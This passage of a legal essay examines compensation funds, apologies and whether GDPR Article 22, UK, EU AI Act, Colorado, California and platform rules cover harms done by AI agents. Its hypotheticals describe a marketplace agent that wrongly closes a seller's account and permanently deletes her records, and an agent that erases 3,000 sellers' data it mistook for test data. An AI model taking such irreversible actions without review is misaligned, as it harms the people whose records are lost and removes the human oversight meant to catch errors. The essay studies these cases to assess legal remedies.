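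A court could correct the incentive by making the platform pay ten times the loss in each of the 20 cases, but the other 180 owners would still get nothing. Calabresi and Melamed explain that even full payment may not be enough for deliberate takings, so the law adds a penalty to stop people from turning every right that requires consent into one they can buy at an official price. By the same reasoning, a platform that knew Alice objected and deleted her recordings anyway should owe more than one whose agent confused two accounts.

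Some losses also have no adequate substitute. A court can set a monetary value on the recordings, as courts do for injuries, but that doesn't mean Alice would have agreed to the exchange. She may accept the money because nothing else is available. Compensation can still be appropriate, since refusing to price the recordings would leave her with nothing, but the prospect of paying her later is a poor reason not to ask her first.

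### Funds, corrections and apologies

A guaranteed fund would pay victims even if the company responsible was bankrupt or nobody could identify it. Under the new EU directive, countries may use or create sector-specific compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of a defective product who can't collect from anyone liable. A levy on developers and deployers of AI agents could finance such a fund.

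If every company paid the same levy, careful companies would help pay for the harm careless ones cause. The fund could charge companies more if their agents cause more claims, and recover payments from those at fault. Britain's scheme is similar in that the victim is paid first and the two firms split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop scams.

The Dutch experience suggests matching the process to the loss. A fund could quickly repay an amount that appears in a bank record. For losses that need individual assessment, it could make a modest first payment and investigate before paying more. It would need enough staff for those investigations, or the people with the most serious losses would wait longest.

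Money also can't correct a false statement. If an agent wrongly tells a landlord that an applicant has a criminal record, the applicant needs a correction sent to the landlord and anyone else who received the claim. The company can send it to all of them only if it kept a record of who they were. The correction may persuade them, but by then the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else. A correction also can't help if the agent disclosed something true, such as a patient's diagnosis.

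The Dutch government's recovery operation aims to recognize the injustice as well as compensate for it, according to Officiële bekendmakingen's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). An apology can provide that recognition even when the loss can't be reversed. Companies sometimes avoid apologizing for fear it will count against them in court. English law reduces this risk because it doesn't treat an apology as in itself an admission of negligence.

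Families whose children went into care also want to know whether the decisions were wrong, and they can't learn that from a general apology. Alice would similarly need the platform to explain which rule selected her account, whether anyone saw her objection and whether another copy might exist.

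## Do automated-decision laws reach what agents do?

Several laws entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, and some let them contest it. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with refused loans and rejected job applications in mind, so it is less clear how they apply to an AI agent that destroys someone's records.

Suppose Ruth sells secondhand books under her own name on a large online marketplace. One night the marketplace's AI agent mistakes her for a seller the company has banned. It closes her account and permanently deletes her listings, her messages with customers and her sales records. No employee looks at the case, and Ruth finds out the next morning.

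The account holder's rights depend on where she lives. None of the laws written for automated decisions guarantees that an objection will stop the deletion. Her best protection before the deletion is an EU law on online platforms, which applies whether software or a person closes the account.

| Law | Does it cover the deletion? | Does it cover Ruth? | Notice | Does a challenge stop the deletion? | Remedy |
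|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably | Yes, unless she trades through a company | General information only | No, though a separate request under Article 18 might | Human review, and compensation for proven damage |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably | Yes, unless she trades through a company | Information about a decision already made | No, with the same possible exception | Human review, and compensation for proven damage |
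| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Probably not | Only if the system counts as high-risk | General information that such a system is in use | No | An explanation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Only if it affects a listed service, such as lending | Probably | General notice before, details within 30 days after | No | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| California's automated-decision rules | Only if it affects a listed service | Yes | General notice before use | Possibly, if she opted out earlier | Human appeal in some cases, and enforcement by regulators |
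| EU platform-to-business regulation | Yes | Yes, even if she trades through a company | Usually 30 days, with reasons | No, but she has the notice period | Complaint, reinstatement or a lawsuit |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | Only if she closed the account by mistake | Yes | A chance to correct her mistake | Not applicable | Cancels the legal effect of her mistake |
| EU duty to let customers correct orders | No, it covers orders | Only as a customer | A chance to check the order | Not applicable | Depends on national law |

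### Is a deletion a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

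The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its preamble notes that a decision "may include a measure". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the word broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

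If producing a number can be a decision, closing Ruth's account and deleting her records probably is one too. Closing the account ends her contract with the marketplace and may cost her most of her income. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), lists a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign that an effect is significant, so the deletion's permanence helps bring it under Article 22.

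The GDPR protects individuals, including sole traders like Ruth. If she had set up a limited company to sell the books, Article 22 would not protect the company, even though the loss would be the same.

### When an employee approves the deletion

Article 22 applies only if the decision is "based solely on automated processing". If an employee had reviewed Ruth's case and agreed with the agent, Ruth could not contest the decision under this article. She could still have other claims, for example if the marketplace had used inaccurate data about her.

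A token approval isn't enough to avoid Article 22. The AEPD recommends checking whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training to assess it, and enough independence, information and time. An employee who approves 200 closures in an hour would struggle to meet this standard. People approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so human approval can remove the Article 22 right without making mistakes much less likely.

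Whether Ruth can contest the closure might therefore depend on what the employee saw and how long the employee spent on it, and Ruth doesn't have the marketplace's evidence of either.

### Stopping a deletion under the GDPR

The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decision-making when collecting their data, including meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Ruth may have received this information years ago in a privacy policy. The GDPR doesn't require the marketplace to warn her before it deletes her account on Thursday.

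Ruth can request an explanation afterward. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain to a person, in a form they can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The company normally has up to a month to reply. An explanation could show that the agent confused her with someone else, but it could not bring back her records.

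Article 18 of the GDPR could work like a hold if Ruth heard about the deletion in time. It lets people ask a company to restrict its use of their data, which generally means the company may store the data but do little else with it. Ruth could request this while the marketplace checks whether it has correctly matched her to the banned seller, or if the marketplace no longer needs her sales records but she needs them for a legal claim. The GDPR counts erasure as a use of data, so a valid restriction should prevent the marketplace from deleting the data it covers.

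Article 18 is a limited way to stop an agent. It covers only personal data, so it might not protect every listing or stock record. It also doesn't require the company to notify the person affected before deleting anything, and an agent could finish the deletion before anyone reads that person's request.

Ruth might instead ask a court to forbid the deletion. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person, and the applicant sought a court order to prevent a repeat. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't itself provide for such an order, but that national law may. Whether Ruth could get one before the deletion would therefore depend on her country's law.

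Once the records are gone, she can claim compensation under Article 82 for financial losses and for other harm, such as distress. She has to prove that the violation caused damage, and the lost sales records may have been her best evidence of what she normally earned.

### Spain and Singapore on irreversible actions

The AEPD published guidance that deals directly with agents on February 18, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guidance notes that some uses of an agent don't involve an automated decision under Article 22, such as sending employees a list of events that match their stated interests.

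Some actions outside Article 22 can still do harm. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that could expose confidential data because it has permission to send emails or transfer files. It expects companies to manage such risks when they design the system, including by making certain actions reversible. It also suggests requiring human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

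These recommendations would have helped Ruth if the marketplace had followed them. But they describe how a company can meet its general duties under the GDPR, and the approval would come from the marketplace's own staff. They don't require the marketplace to tell Ruth about the deletion or let her object first.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises companies to set limits on what an agent can do before deploying it, and to consider whether its actions can be reversed. It also recommends human approval at important points, including before irreversible actions. The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Like the Spanish guidance, it focuses on how organizations control their agents, not on giving outsiders a way to stop them.

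### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR. The revised article would state when companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

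National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem less willing to go that far. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise text that kept the prohibition and its three exceptions. But the text would make the contract exception easier to use by adding that a fully automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

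Under the current rules, Ruth could argue that the marketplace didn't need to let software close her account, because an employee could have checked the match. The April text would weaken this argument. She would still have the right to contest the decision, since the exception requires it, but the marketplace could more easily justify having no employee review the decision until she complained.

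The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament on data protection and electronic privacy. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

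### Britain's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new rules drop the general prohibition and let companies make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

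The British rules define a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, so a token approval doesn't count as involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the decision to close Ruth's account would probably qualify.

The marketplace must give her information about such decisions and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. But the duty to inform applies to decisions "taken" about her, and nothing in these articles delays a decision's effect, so the marketplace could delete her records overnight and send her the information the next morning.

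Since June 2026, British organizations have also had to provide a way to make data-protection complaints, and must acknowledge each one within 30 days. Thirty days is much too long to wait when a deletion is pending, though it may be reasonable for a dispute over inaccurate data that the company still has.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates certain systems as high-risk based on their use. Its list includes uses in education, employment, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. Closing a bookseller's marketplace account probably isn't on the list. If Ruth were a delivery courier and the agent ended her contract, the employment category could apply, because it includes decisions to end work-related contracts.

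Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system and its risks, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. An overseer can't reverse a permanent deletion, so oversight has to come before the agent acts, but Article 14 doesn't set a waiting period to make that possible.

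Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign trained people to oversee it and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the system makes or helps make decisions about individuals, the organization must also tell them that it uses a high-risk system, under Article 26(11). After a courier's account is deleted, the logs could help her find out what happened. But if the company has only told her that it uses AI to manage contracts, she won't know in advance when the agent will end hers.

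Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed.

The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules. The Parliament and Council agreed a new timetable in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Articles 14 and 26 now apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into certain other regulated products, such as toys and lifts, the date is August 2, 2028.

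Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original start date of August 2, 2026 may still apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A courier who requested an explanation today might be told that the right exists but that her employer's system isn't yet legally high-risk.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new law replaced the earlier requirements for risk management and impact assessments with requirements for notices, explanations and human review, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

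The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) suits agents better than the GDPR in one respect, because its wording says a "consequential decision" can be a "decision, determination, or action". Ruth wouldn't have to argue that a deletion is a decision.

She would have more trouble showing that it concerned one of the services the law lists: education, employment, housing, finance and lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. An ordinary account for selling books doesn't seem to fit any of these. If the marketplace also ran her payment account, she could argue that the agent had cut off a financial service. But the law exempts technology used for fraud prevention, so the marketplace might reply that the agent was trying to keep out a banned fraudster.

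If the law did apply, the marketplace would have to give notice beforehand that it uses automated technology for such decisions. It could do this with a prominent public notice, such as a link on the page where customers use the service. After an outcome that harms the customer, the marketplace would have 30 days to describe the decision, the technology's role in it and the customer's rights.

Ruth could then request a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to override the decision, must consider the relevant available evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. These requirements are demanding when the decision is a refused loan, but after an account is deleted, the available evidence might no longer include the messages and sales records that would show who Ruth is. The law requires companies to keep compliance records for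 three years, but these don't necessarily include a customer's own files.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so Ruth can't sue under it, though it preserves her rights under other laws. Until 2030, if a violation is considered fixable, the attorney general must generally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. If the violation is a missing explanation, the company could fix it by sending one, and Ruth still wouldn't have her records. The attorney general is writing more detailed rules, which may not be final until close to the law's start date, according to National Law Review.

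### California

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that include requirements for automated decision-making technology. They fall under the state's consumer privacy law, which covers larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. The requirements apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until January 1, 2027 to meet these requirements.

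Work as an independent contractor also counts, so a freelance designer who gets jobs through a platform has a stronger case than Ruth, whose selling books to the public fits the category less well. Being a trader wouldn't exclude her, because California's privacy law, unlike many others, covers people acting in a business capacity.

The rules come closer than the others to letting people object in advance. A business must notify people before it uses the technology on their data, and must generally let them opt out. It can't use the technology for the decision if the person opts out before it starts, but it has up to 15 business days to stop if they opt out later. An agent can delete an account in seconds, so a later opt-out could easily come too late.

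A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules don't distinguish between reversible and irreversible decisions. An appeal may be a fair substitute for opting out of an automated loan decision, but it can't undo a permanent deletion that opting out might have prevented.

### Notice before a platform closes an account

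Ruth would be better protected in the EU, where a 2019 regulation governs how online platforms treat the businesses that use them. It covers individuals and companies that offer goods to consumers through a marketplace. If the marketplace wants to end its service to a seller, it must normally send her its reasons at least 30 days beforehand.

There are exceptions, such as when another law requires an immediate closure or when the marketplace can show that the seller has repeatedly broken its terms. The marketplace couldn't show that about Ruth, because someone else committed the violations, so closing her account overnight would have broken the regulation.

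The marketplace must also let Ruth clarify the facts through its complaints process, though marketplaces with fewer than 50 employees and limited revenue don't have to run one. A complaint doesn't automatically stop the closure, but 30 days would give her time to download her records and show that she isn't the banned seller. If the marketplace reverses the closure, it has to reinstate her and restore access to her data, which is possible only if the data still exists.

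The Commission's 2025 proposals would repeal most of this regulation but keep the rules on closures and complaints until the end of 2032. The Council's April text would also keep those rules until then, but it would remove the provisions on mediation and on lawsuits by organizations that represent businesses. It would also remove a duty to tell sellers in advance what access they will have to their data after the contract ends. With that information, Ruth could have known to keep her own copies.

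A separate EU directive covers couriers, drivers and others who work through online platforms. Member states had to put it into national law by December 2, 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can request a review. If the platform violated the worker's rights and can't correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. The directive wouldn't protect Ruth, because she sells goods rather than her labor.

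### Correcting a mistake before it counts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers automated agents. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can initiate actions or respond to them without human review, which easily includes today's AI agents.

Section 10 covers people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Suppose Ruth wants to order 10 boxes from a supplier's automated system but types 100. If the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, she can cancel the order's legal effect. To do so, she must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the boxes, and not have benefited from them. The supplier can't remove this right by contract.

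A supplier can avoid such cancellations by showing customers their order and asking them to confirm it. This gives suppliers a reason to add a pause before the transaction, though the law doesn't specify its length. The EU's Electronic Commerce Directive goes further and requires online sellers to give customers a way to find and correct input errors before they order, unless the parties are businesses that have agreed otherwise.

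Both laws are better suited to mistakes by people than by agents. If Ruth's own shopping agent orders 100 boxes, section 10 may not help her, because it covers an error "made by the individual". She would then have to rely on general contract law, which is less favorable to her. In Europe, the seller would offer a chance to correct the order, but her agent could click through the confirmation page without noticing anything wrong.

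These laws also don't help with the loss of her account. If she had pressed "close account" by mistake, section 10 might cancel the legal effect of her request, but it couldn't restore deleted files. It wouldn't apply if the marketplace's agent made the mistake.

Payment law has a similar difficulty. In Britain, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. But if a customer authorized her agent to pay suppliers and it pays the wrong one, the bank may argue that she consented. She also generally can't cancel a payment order once the bank has received it, unless she scheduled it for a later date. Britain opened a consultation on payments in July 2026, so its rules may change. To cover an agent's mistakes, a refund right would have to depend on more than whether the customer gave the agent permission to pay.

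### Is existing law flexible enough?

Some regulators and lawyers think existing law can handle agents without a new legal category. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the AEPD distinguishes between who carries out an action and who is responsible for it. If the agent deletes Ruth's account on its own, the marketplace is still responsible under the GDPR, even though no employee chose her account.

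*SCHUFA* also supports this view, because the Court looked at which step determined the outcome rather than just accepting the companies' description of their roles. A court could do the same with an agent. Even when there is no decision, a company still has general duties to keep data secure and design its systems carefully. These duties can also apply to whatever replaces today's agents, while a law written specifically for today's agents might quickly become outdated.

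The opposing view is that laws built around individual decisions miss much of what agents do. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. The agent may search calendars, query other systems and send messages without a human deciding on any step. Each step may seem too minor to count as a significant decision, even if the steps together cause a client to lose an important meeting.

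The marketplace's agent could cause Ruth's account to be deleted in the same way. On Monday it labels her account a likely duplicate. On Tuesday it hides her listings, and on Wednesday it moves her records to temporary storage, which another program empties a week later. Emptying the storage is the first permanent step, and by then there may be no program making a choice about Ruth.

If the later steps draw strongly on Monday's label, a court could treat the label as the decision, much as the court in *SCHUFA* treated the credit score. Ruth's right to contest would then arise more than a week before the deletion. But she could use it only if she knew about the label, and Article 22 doesn't require the marketplace to tell her when the agent applies it.

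Accidental deletions are harder to fit into these laws. Suppose the agent mistakes a storage volume for test data and erases the records of 3,000 sellers, including Ruth's. The agent made a choice about the volume, not the sellers, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and Colorado's law covers only actions "about a consumer". If the deletion destroys personal data, the GDPR treats it as a data breach. The marketplace must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the sellers if the risk to them is high. The sellers may be entitled to compensation, but they have no decision to contest.

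Deleting an account's messages can also harm people other than the account holder. One of Ruth's customers might need the deleted messages to prove that she described a book as a signed first edition. The GDPR protects his personal data in those messages, but the agent's decision was about Ruth, so he may not have a right to contest it under Article 22. The platform regulation wouldn't entitle him to the 30-day notice either.

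Courts could narrow these gaps by interpreting "decision" even more broadly, but Article 22 is poorly suited to covering everything an agent does. It prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so a very broad reading could also prevent useful actions, such as freezing an account that a thief has just taken over. The requirement of a significant effect would exclude trivial actions but not the account freeze. The marketplace could rely on the contract exception, but it would have to show that freezing the account automatically was necessary.

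A broader reading also wouldn't give people more time. In the original case, Ruth can already make a good argument that closing her account was a decision. If she wins, the marketplace has to let a person review the closure. That person may agree with her entirely, but the review comes after the account is closed. The 30-day notice for sellers protects her better because it applies before the closure, but it covers only certain businesses that use online platforms. A customer who stores family photographs with the same company gets no notice under that regulation.
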